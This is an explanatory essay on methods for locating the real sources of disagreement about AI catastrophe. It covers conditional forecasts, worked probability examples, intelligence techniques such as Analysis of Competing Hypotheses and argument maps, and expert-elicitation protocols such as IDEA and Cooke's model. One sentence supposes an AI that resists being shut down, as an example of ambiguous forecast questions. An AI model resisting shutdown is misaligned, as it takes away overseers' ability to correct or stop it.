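# Finding the Real Sources of Disagreement About AI Catastrophe: Methods and Evidence

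## What a crux is and how two people can disagree about AI catastrophe

Informed people's estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects this century range from far below 1% to above 50%. High estimates are common among AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. Low estimates are common among *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. Some well-known computer scientists share their doubts. According to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter article from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, skeptics tend to expect gradual change and to think humanity is resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts.

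The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" describe how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, not how much the person cares. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a project that brought the two groups together, quotes a skeptic who considers even a 1% risk high.

In this literature, the *ultimate question* is the main matter in dispute, usually whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An *existential catastrophe* means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view on the ultimate question. The same question may be a crux for one forecaster and irrelevant to another. Rosenberg and colleagues also want a crux to have a realistic chance of changing minds, so they use *red flag* for an event that would cause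 great alarm, however improbable it is.

### One gap, two possible sources

A self-described outsider complained in *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, that it was not clear where exactly people disagree. Headline numbers do not help much with this, as a made-up example shows. Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 4% and Ben puts it at about 42%. Each of them reached the figure by asking whether anyone will build dangerous AI, and then how likely a catastrophe is if someone does and if nobody does. The rule for combining the answers is

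P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built).

At least two sets of answers lead to the same pair of totals.

| | Someone builds dangerous AI | Catastrophe if someone does | Catastrophe if nobody does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one, Ana | 5% | 70% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Case one, Ben | 60% | 70% | 0.5% | 42.2% |
| Case two, Ana | 60% | 6% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
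| Case two, Ben | 60% | 70% | 0.5% | 42.2% |

In case one, Ana's sum is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 4%. Ben's is 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 0.5%, or 42.2%. They disagree only about whether anyone will build the thing. That question is the crux because either answer would bring them to the same estimate, 70% if they learned that someone had built it and 0.5% if they learned that nobody ever would.

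The same news has a different effect in case two, where Ana's sum is 0.60 × 6% + 0.40 × 0.5%. If they learn that someone will build dangerous AI, Ana goes to 6% and Ben to 70%, and the gap between them grows from 38 points to 64. If they learn that nobody will, the gap vanishes. Both think the first outcome is 60% likely, so the gap they should expect after hearing the answer is 0.60 × 64, or 38.4 points, the same as now. Whether anyone builds dangerous AI is still a crux for Ben, since the answer would move him a long way, but he and Ana already agree on how likely it is. They disagree about what would happen afterwards, for instance whether people could keep such a system under control, and if Ana adopted Ben's view of that, she would share his estimate of 42%.

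Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example of case one, in which Alice puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%.

Whether the real dispute resembles case one or case two depends on the wording of the question about building. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%, which looks like case two. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, which looks much more like case one.

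### Conditional forecasts

The two middle columns of figures in the table are *conditional forecasts*, the probabilities a person gives to one event on the assumption that another has or has not happened. They are the basic tool for finding cruxes. A person's present forecast must equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. If someone thinks a certain dangerous AI capability has a 35% chance of appearing, and gives catastrophe a 20% chance overall and a 28% chance if the capability appears, their forecast if it does not appear must be about 15.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated their participants' "if not" forecasts this way instead of asking for them.

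The constraint also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will end up above 1%. Small expected movements among skeptics are therefore partly due to arithmetic and do not show that skeptics are closed-minded.

A conditional forecast can reflect what someone thinks an event would cause or what they think it would signal about the world. Suppose Ben says he would be more worried if a government passed strict AI rules. He may think the rules would be harmful, but more likely he thinks a government would pass them only if AI had already become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that most of their participants answered in this second, all-things-considered way, so their forecasts show what an event would signal but little about what it would cause.

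For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year that asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The pace of progress evidently matters to the typical expert, but we can't tell from two medians whether it also explains why experts disagree with one another.

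### What kind of question lies at the crux

Ana and Ben's table shows where they disagree but not what kind of disagreement they have, which determines what could settle it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts the premises of arguments about AI from podcast interviews into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. According to the paper, data collection can resolve differences over facts, research and critical tests can narrow differences over causes, and forecasts can change as evidence accumulates. Differences over definitions call for translation, and differences over values call for negotiation or a new framing.

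People who define their terms differently can easily seem to disagree about the world. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star and three others might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say one in six, since you know of only one. If asked whether a star could come up, you could reasonably say four in six. Similarly, if Ana reports how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe and Ben reports how far the evidence leaves one possible, they can give very different numbers and hold the same opinion. People also define "catastrophe" differently. An event that kills a tenth of humanity counts in the 2026 survey but falls far short of the existential catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about.

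Disagreements about AI catastrophe often mix facts, forecasts and causal claims. Koçak and colleagues compared interviews with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about a forecast, whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about a causal claim, whether an ecosystem of many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. They also disagree about a factual question, whether the historical pattern of countermeasures catching up with new technology covers dangers that allow no second chance. Koçak and colleagues call four other differences derivative because they would disappear if the two men settled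 the question of gradual arrival. A list of everything two people disagree about is therefore a poor guide to the source of their disagreement.

The role of values is clearer in another of the comparisons, a related debate about AI and loneliness. Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI reduces loneliness. Andrew Huberman does not contest the measured reductions, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question, which further measurement of loneliness would not settle. Values should matter little in forecasting a well-defined event, but they matter again in deciding what to do about it. One skeptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the forecast and agree about the policy, or the reverse.

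The remaining kind of disagreement is about which people and what kinds of argument to trust. It has no separate category in the scheme of Koçak and colleagues. Skeptics in the 2023 project relied on *base rates*, or how often similar events have happened, and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants thought past cases were a bad guide to an unprecedented technology. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that this species will go on living beside something smarter than itself.

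The conditional forecasts show the extent of this distrust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what their forecasts would be if highly respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, changed their minds about the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast was 6% if the researchers did and 32% if they did not. The skeptics' median was 0.10% either way. Skeptics did respond to superforecasters. Their median was 1% if that group changed its mind and 0.02% if it didn't. Participants probably saw a change of mind by people whose reasoning they respect as a sign that something persuasive had happened, rather than as a reason to defer to them.

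Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with identical prior beliefs, and common knowledge of each other's rationality and conclusions, must assign the same probability to a claim. People who disagree in practice rarely meet those conditions, and the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out.

### The reason a person gives and the reason that moves them

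People do not always know, or say, what their opinion depends on. An entry that Pablo created on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the idea of a "true rejection", a person's actual reason for rejecting a view, which goes back to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a critic raises an objection, somebody answers it fully, and the critic still rejects the view, then the objection may have been sincere but was not the crux.

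In the 2023 project, a skeptic with the alias Flint wrote that extinction would first require AI with a major physical presence in people's lives. Flint also thought it 75% likely that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, but forecast a 1.10% chance of catastrophe whether or not such a robot appeared. These views are consistent, since a robot that builds a model car is a long way from machines throughout daily life. Still, anyone who chose this robot question because of Flint's stated argument would have chosen one whose answer didn't change Flint's forecast.

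Transcripts have a related bias toward facts. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers stated 91% of their factual premises but only about three-fifths of their evaluations and definitions. They also warn that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement may come from worldviews people find hard to articulate, or from motives unrelated to evidence.

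### Three tests for a method

Given all this, how can anyone tell whether a method has found the real source of a disagreement? Three questions make a workable standard.

1. *Recognition.* Do both sides accept the proposed crux as theirs?
2. *Gap.* Does assuming an answer to it shrink the distance between them?
3. *Follow-through.* When the answer arrives, do people move as they said they would?

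Checking that people recognize a proposed crux as their own guards against an analyst's tidy but mistaken account of what they think. Koçak and colleagues compared speakers, many of whom had never met, and acknowledge that in a real exchange, clarification and concession might resolve some differences and open up others. Their map of the disagreement may be right, but the speakers have not confirmed it. It also isn't enough for each side to be able to recite the other's arguments, because Ana could summarize Ben's case perfectly and still be wrong about which part of it he would give up last.

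Ana and Ben's table illustrates the gap test. The test has to count both possible answers, weighted by their likelihood, because a yes can bring two people's forecasts closer together while a no moves them further apart. It can also mislead when the two people imagine different events. If they are asked to assume that an AI resists being shut down, a concerned forecaster may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a skeptic pictures a harmless episode that only technically fits the wording. Their conditional forecasts then differ even if the same actual event would shift their views equally.

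Follow-through is the hardest test to run because it means waiting, and existing evidence gives reason to doubt people's predictions about themselves. In three experiments, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, found that supposing an event changed people's judgments less than learning that it was true. Conditional forecasts might therefore understate how far people will move. Work on political experts suggests that such forecasts overstate it. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Philip Tetlock's book of that name, experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") moved about 59% of the prescribed distance when events surprised them. Experts devoted to one big idea ("hedgehogs") moved 19%, and in some exercises moved the wrong way. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, had already described how experts protected failed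 conditional forecasts by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly occurred. The political evidence is probably the better guide for AI, because it concerns professionals with positions to defend.

Concerned participants in the 2023 project often expected particular policies to change their forecasts very little. Yet during the two-month project, a few cut their forecasts substantially because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30% and gave this as part of the reason.

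Two people can find a crux without coming to agree. Ana and Ben can establish firmly that they differ over whether people could control a dangerous AI, yet remain at 4% and 42% for years because nobody has the evidence that would settle it. They can also converge for reasons unconnected with any crux, such as fatigue, politeness, or an event in the news. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes something similar among scholars who had run joint studies with intellectual rivals. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One scholar in the last group said the work had shown when their own intuition holds and when their rival's does.

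People outside the dispute can use such a result even if Ana and Ben never change their minds. In case one, a government would do best to fund better forecasts of what AI developers will build. In case two, those forecasts would not bring Ana and Ben any closer to agreement, and the government should fund research on control instead.

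## Competing hypotheses and argument maps in intelligence analysis since the 1970s

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with disagreements of this kind. Their analysts read the same secret reports, reach opposite conclusions about a danger that may never materialize, and must then explain to a government why they differ. Since the 1970s agencies have gradually adopted *structured analytic techniques*, which are fixed procedures for writing out an analyst's reasoning so that colleagues can inspect it.

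### Team A and Team B

In the mid-1970s, US officials disagreed about why the Soviet Union was building so many nuclear missiles. A board of presidential advisers thought the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, understated the Soviet threat. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board proposed a "competitive analysis" in 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, postponed it, and his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

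Three outside panels, together known as Team B, examined the same data as the government's analysts, Team A. Two panels worked on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The teams wrote their drafts separately and then met formally three times.

The committee found that the two sides had a real exchange of views on the technical questions but settled much less about Soviet objectives. It blamed the choice of panel members, who represented only one segment of opinion, and the agencies' decision to send fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious authorities. Senator Gary Hart went further and said the exercise disguised a political effort to obtain a bleaker estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan saw nothing wrong with the selection, because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading and it made sense to pick people who doubted them.

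The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sympathized with Team B, thought this made the inquiry pointless and offered his own explanation of the disagreement. He argued that the official estimates measured Soviet forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Team B believed that Soviet planners meant to fight and win a nuclear war. A more accurate count of missiles could not settle this disagreement, because missiles beyond the number needed for retaliation have little use under the American doctrine but would be expected from planners who meant to win.

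Wallop may well have identified the crux. But he sympathized with Team B, was writing more than a year after the exercise, and complained that some of Team B's critics were playing down the clash. The exercise produced two opposing cases, but neither side stated what would change its mind. It also left other premises largely unexamined. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a later study of the Soviet buildup, argues that even a theoretical ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike probably could not have brought Moscow any tangible political gain.

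Team B's report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), blamed the official estimates' faults partly on rivalry between agencies and on the habit of viewing each Soviet weapons program in isolation. The Senate committee wanted future estimates to state differences of judgment openly and give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each judgment.

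### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) mainly because he worried that analysts pick the likeliest explanation, look for support and stop when they find some, although most of what they find would fit other explanations too. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, which drew on psychological research into how people judge incomplete information. Structured techniques remained largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. A US law then made them mandatory in 2004 (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*).

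The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps. Suppose an analyst called Nina has to explain why an army has massed on a neighbor's border.

1. Nina lists the possible explanations with colleagues who hold different views. They settle on an invasion, a bluff to extract concessions, and an exercise.
2. She lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't.
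3. She draws a matrix and works across each row, scoring how well that item fits each hypothesis. Current versions of the method use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Invasion | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have arrived at the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The government is demanding territory from its neighbor | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blood supplies have reached field hospitals near the border | 2 | −2 | −2 |
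| The government has not called up reservists | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−1** | **−2** | **−3** |

4. She rewords any unclear hypotheses and deletes the tanks, which fit all three.
5. She works down the columns and adds up only the negative scores. Heuer reasoned that analysts can compile a long list of supporting evidence for almost any hypothesis, so the best one is usually the one with the least against it. Here that is invasion.
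6. She checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items. Without the blood supplies, nothing would count against a bluff and it would come first.
7. She reports how likely each of the three explanations is, including the ones she thinks improbable.
8. She writes down which future events would change her mind, so that she can't easily explain them away if they happen.

Heuer regarded the totals as a rough ranking that an analyst could overrule.

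Suppose that Nina's colleague Omar fills in the same matrix and differs from her in one cell. Omar thinks an army that wanted its threat believed would send blood too, so he scores the blood supplies 1 under "bluff". His total for "bluff" is then 0, which ranks that hypothesis first. Nina and Omar can see that they should discuss what bluffing armies do with blood supplies. Heuer claimed this as a benefit of the method, saying that when others disagree with an analyst, the matrix can highlight "the precise area of disagreement" and discussion can then turn to its source.

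### Diagnosticity

Evidence is *diagnostic* if it affects how likely the hypotheses are relative to one another. In Heuer's illustration, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is. Another example in the chapter is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein might say that Iraq would not retaliate whether or not he planned an attack, so the statement would have no diagnostic value. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be diagnostic, because they are more likely if an attack is coming.

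Analysts need to treat missing evidence the same way. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then India tested them. Heuer advised asking whether analysts could have expected to see signs of a test if India had been hiding its preparations. If not, they could conclude very little from the absence of signs.

Heuer also suggested a numerical version, in which the analyst estimates the probability of seeing each item if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of the evidence on any two hypotheses:

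odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if invasion) ÷ P(evidence if bluff).

The tanks are equally likely either way, so they don't change the odds. Setting the exercise aside, suppose Nina and Omar both thought a bluff was four times as likely as an invasion before the blood supplies arrived. Nina thinks there is a 60% chance that an invading army would send blood and a 5% chance that a bluffing army would. The ratio is 12, and multiplying her earlier odds by 12 gives three to one in favor of invasion, or 75%. Omar's figures are 60% and 50%, so his ratio is 1.2 and he arrives at about 23%. If Nina accepted Omar's 50%, she would also arrive at about 23%, so this cell passes the gap test from the previous section.

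The matrix can also leave out a crux entirely. A third analyst, Priya, agrees with Nina about every item of evidence. But she remembers that this army has massed on the border many times without invading, so she starts out thinking a bluff is 48 times as likely as an invasion. After the blood supplies arrive, she puts the probability of invasion at 20%. Her matrix is identical to Nina's, although her conclusion is close to Omar's. Priya could add the army's history as a row, because Heuer wanted assumptions on the list, but the procedure has no step for combining a base rate with the other evidence. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 AI project disagreed partly about base rates, so a matrix might well have left out an important part of their dispute.

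### What happened when analysts used the matrix

Agencies taught these techniques for years with little evidence that they worked. Artner, Girven and Bruce noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017) that they had received little systematic evaluation.

The most informative experiment on ACH involved 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization. Two papers report on it, so they are not independent evidence. Mandel and colleagues measured the analysts' accuracy, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written work. The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

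Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The materials gave each tribe's share of the population and the frequency of 12 traits within each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. If the traits are independent, the correct answer by Bayes' theorem is the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

ACH did not help the analysts find the right answer. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The trained group's estimates were also less accurate, off by 26 percentage points compared with 21, but with so few people both differences could be due to chance. Only three trained analysts, compared with 13 untrained ones, used the tribes'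 population shares, which are the kind of information that separates Priya from Nina.

Mandel and colleagues also asked the analysts how useful each trait was for identifying the man's tribe, and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the trained group and 0.17 in the untrained group. This is encouraging for anyone looking for cruxes, because people who can tell which facts bear on a question are better placed to find out what they disagree about. However, the trained analysts who judged usefulness best were hardly any more accurate about the tribes than other trained analysts, whereas in the untrained group the better judges of usefulness were also more accurate.

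The written work gives more reason for doubt. Only five of the 25 trained analysts ignored supporting evidence, as the method requires, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. By contrast, all 16 untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check reached conclusions that followed from their earlier judgments. If Nina's matrix favors an invasion but she reports a bluff, comparing her matrix with Omar's may not show where she and Omar disagree.

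Step eight also produced less than Heuer hoped. Eighteen trained analysts together listed 68 future signs to watch for. Nineteen would have counted against the analyst's conclusion, 22 would have counted in favor, and 27 could have counted either way.

A matrix can even create disagreement among analysts who largely agree. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who is quick to use −2 gives B −6 and ranks A first. An analyst who is slow to use it gives B −3 and ranks B first, and someone in between gets a tie. (The paper reverses the two rankings, but the problem is real.) Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a broader version of this criticism in 2018. They argued that dividing one judgment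 into many small ones creates more opportunities for random variation, and that techniques that push against one bias, such as overconfidence, can worsen its opposite.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence problems do not come with four well-defined hypotheses and exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues accept that the task was artificial, but they see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a poorly defined one. Their reply is reasonable for accuracy but less convincing for disagreement, because everyone in the experiment had the same complete information and nobody had to compare their matrix with a colleague's.

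Improving accuracy and diagnosing disagreement can require opposite methods. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across all 50 people, which cut the analysts' average error by 61%. Averaging Nina's 75% and Omar's 23% might likewise give a better forecast than either, but the average would not show that they disagree about blood supplies.

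There is little evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps two analysts find out why they differ. Heuer argued in 2007 that it helps collaborators understand their differences and makes arguments less personal, but Dhami and colleagues found little empirical support for this. In the closest study they describe, by Convertino and others in 2008, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Bias toward the favored hypothesis remained in all the groups and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that a mixture of opinions may reduce the bias, but the study can't show whether ACH does, because every group used it.

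### Assumption checks and devil's advocates

Analysts often pair ACH with a simpler technique called a *key assumptions check*, in which they write down everything that has to be true for their conclusion to hold and question each item. Two people who do this separately can compare lists, and an assumption that only one of them accepts is a good candidate for a crux.

*A Tradecraft Primer*, the US government's 2009 guide to these methods, also covers *devil's advocacy*, in which someone builds the best possible case against a view that the group holds firmly. This can expose weak reasoning, but the advocate may not believe the case. A report from the National Academies distinguishes such deliberate opposition from genuine disagreement. Nina would still need to ask Omar what would change his mind, because an advocate can only tell her what someone might say against an invasion.

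### Argument maps

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, complains that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blame failures on emotion and psychological bias and overlook errors of logic. *Argument mapping* deals with logic directly. The analyst writes the main claim at the top of a diagram, puts the reasons for it underneath, attaches objections to whatever they challenge, and then looks for premises that nobody has stated. Part of a map of Nina's argument might look like this:

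- **Claim:** The army is preparing to invade.
  - **Reason:** The army has sent blood supplies to the border.
  - **Hidden premise:** An army sends blood supplies to a border only if it is preparing to invade.
    - **Objection:** An army that wants its threat believed would send them too.
  - **Objection:** The government has not called up reservists.

The map is useful because it exposes the hidden premise. Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher who developed mapping software and helped bring the technique to intelligence analysts, teaches people to find such premises by checking that every important term in a claim also appears in the premises that support it. Here, "invasion" appears in the claim but not in the reason, so a premise is missing. Once Nina writes it down, Omar can see what he rejects, whereas the matrix would have shown only that they gave the blood supplies different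 scores.

The evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes mostly from students. In 2018, Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students improved on a law-school test of logical reasoning by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. The trial was not randomized, and the students also received weekly individual feedback, so the mapping may not account for all of the improvement. Dhami and colleagues describe a smaller study, by Murukannaiah and others in 2015, of 20 students who used either ordinary ACH or a version with prompts for premises and critical questions. Those with the prompts stated more of their assumptions and reasoned in a more repeatable way. This finding is more relevant to identifying cruxes, although the study did not test whether people who disagreed could use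 the resulting analyses to locate their dispute.

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, paid for two larger attempts to combine structured reasoning with group work. One was SWARM, a University of Melbourne project that Van Gelder helped lead. On its online platform, analysts draft competing analyses of a problem, comment on one another's work and turn the strongest analysis into a report. SWARM aimed to produce better-reasoned reports, which requires a group to choose between analyses but not to establish why the analysts disagreed.

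Ordinary argument maps show how claims are connected but not how strongly, so Nina and Omar could agree on every box and still give them different weights. BARD, software developed at Monash University, addresses this by having users build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows usually run from causes to effects and each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. Hemmi writes in *Bayesian Reasoning For Better Thinking* that analysts can use the software to test competing arguments and examine the impact of different pieces of evidence. BARD also guides groups through a version of the Delphi method, in which people give their judgments separately and revise them after seeing those of others.

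In principle, BARD is very close to a tool for finding cruxes. Omar could replace Nina's 5% with his own 50%, leave everything else unchanged and see her forecast fall from 75% to 23%. Priya could change the starting odds, which a matrix leaves out. But BARD's developers built it to help a group produce one good analysis, and evaluated it on that basis. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) compared groups that used the system with people working alone, and the developers have reported that it aids problem solving, reasoning and collaboration. This kind of comparison can't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having colleagues, and a better joint answer doesn't show that the members found out why they had disagreed.

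### The case for transparency

Some defenders of structured techniques base their case on benefits other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning more transparent and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. An organization that writes down its reasoning can review it as events develop and learn from its mistakes.

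This defense is more relevant to finding cruxes than a claim about accuracy would be, because Nina and Omar could learn exactly where they differ even if both are wrong about the army. But a written record is transparent only if it contains the reasoning that led to the conclusion. Nine of the 25 British analysts who had just learned ACH reached conclusions that did not match their matrices. A colleague who disagreed with one of these nine would have done better to ask for the reasons behind the conclusion than to study the matrix.

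## Structured questioning of experts in environmental science

Environmental agencies face disagreements like Nina and Omar's over much longer periods. A government has to decide how high to build a sea wall decades before anyone can measure how high the sea will rise, and the scientists it consults give different answers. Granger Morgan, who studies engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, has interviewed climate scientists about such questions since the 1990s. In *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, Morgan (2003) argues that people who want complete knowledge before acting assume that inaction does little harm.

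*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgments, and the reasons for them, from experts. It uses numbers because experts can use the same word for different probabilities. In 1997 Morgan asked a committee of scientists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely" when judging whether a chemical causes cancer. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

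### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The best-known group procedure is *Delphi*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War.

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons, usually without names.
3. Each expert privately revises, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Delphi's anonymity makes it easier for a junior scientist to contradict a famous one. But the organizers usually hope for a consensus, according to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of a report that Morgan led. The format also rarely leaves room for much technical detail. These features make Delphi an awkward tool for finding cruxes. If two oceanographers start with estimates of 10% and 60% and both finish at 35%, they may have resolved their disagreement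 or just split the difference.

Mark Burgman, Victoria Hemming, Anca Hanea and other researchers on environmental risk developed a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which doesn't require consensus. Suppose a group has to predict what share of a reef will be covered by living coral next year.

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the evidence and privately writes down the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
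2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts compare their evidence and their reading of the question.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately answers again.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second answers, often as a simple average.

The discussion exposes disagreements about definitions. For example, an expert's figure may be unusually high because they counted bleached coral as living, and they can correct this before the second estimate.

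Hemming, Burgman, Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 paper on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, asked them about 14 future events and conditions, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved both. Relying on the most eminent person would have been a poor substitute for the group. William Sutherland and Burgman write in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that highly regarded experts routinely judge no better than novices, and they want policymakers to test experts as rigorously as they test data.

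As with BARD, better group answers don't show that the members found out why they differed. Discussion also doesn't necessarily make people more certain. In a study of threats to New Zealand bays, working in groups made experts more consistent but also more uncertain (*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*).

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke took the idea of testing experts further. In his *classical model*, experts answer both the *target questions* that the organizers care about and *calibration questions* whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Their performance on the calibration questions determines how much their opinions count on the target questions.

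An expert gives three numbers for each quantity: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about one of the true answers to 20 calibration questions should fall in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle ranges and one in the highest.

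Suppose three oceanographers, Rosa, Sam and Tomas, answer 20 questions about recent ocean measurements.

| | True answers in each range | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 94% |
| Sam | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 0.026 | 2.0 | 0.052 | 6% |
| Tomas | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | below cutoff | 0% |

The accuracy score comes from a statistical test of how far the observed shares *s* depart from the promised shares *p*, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. For *N* questions the test computes

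r = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p).

Sam's shares are 15%, 35%, 30% and 20%, which gives r = 9.3. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance only about 2.6% of the time, so Sam's accuracy is 0.026. The information score, invented here for simplicity, is higher for narrower ranges. Sam's ranges are narrower than Rosa's, but too many true answers fall outside them. Each expert's weight is the product of their two scores, divided by the total of these products for everyone above a cutoff, here an accuracy of 0.01.

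Now the organizers ask how likely a major Atlantic current is to lose more than half its strength by 2100. Rosa says 20%, Sam 60% and Tomas 90%. Cooke's weights give 0.94 × 20% + 0.06 × 60%, or about 22%, while a simple average gives 57%.

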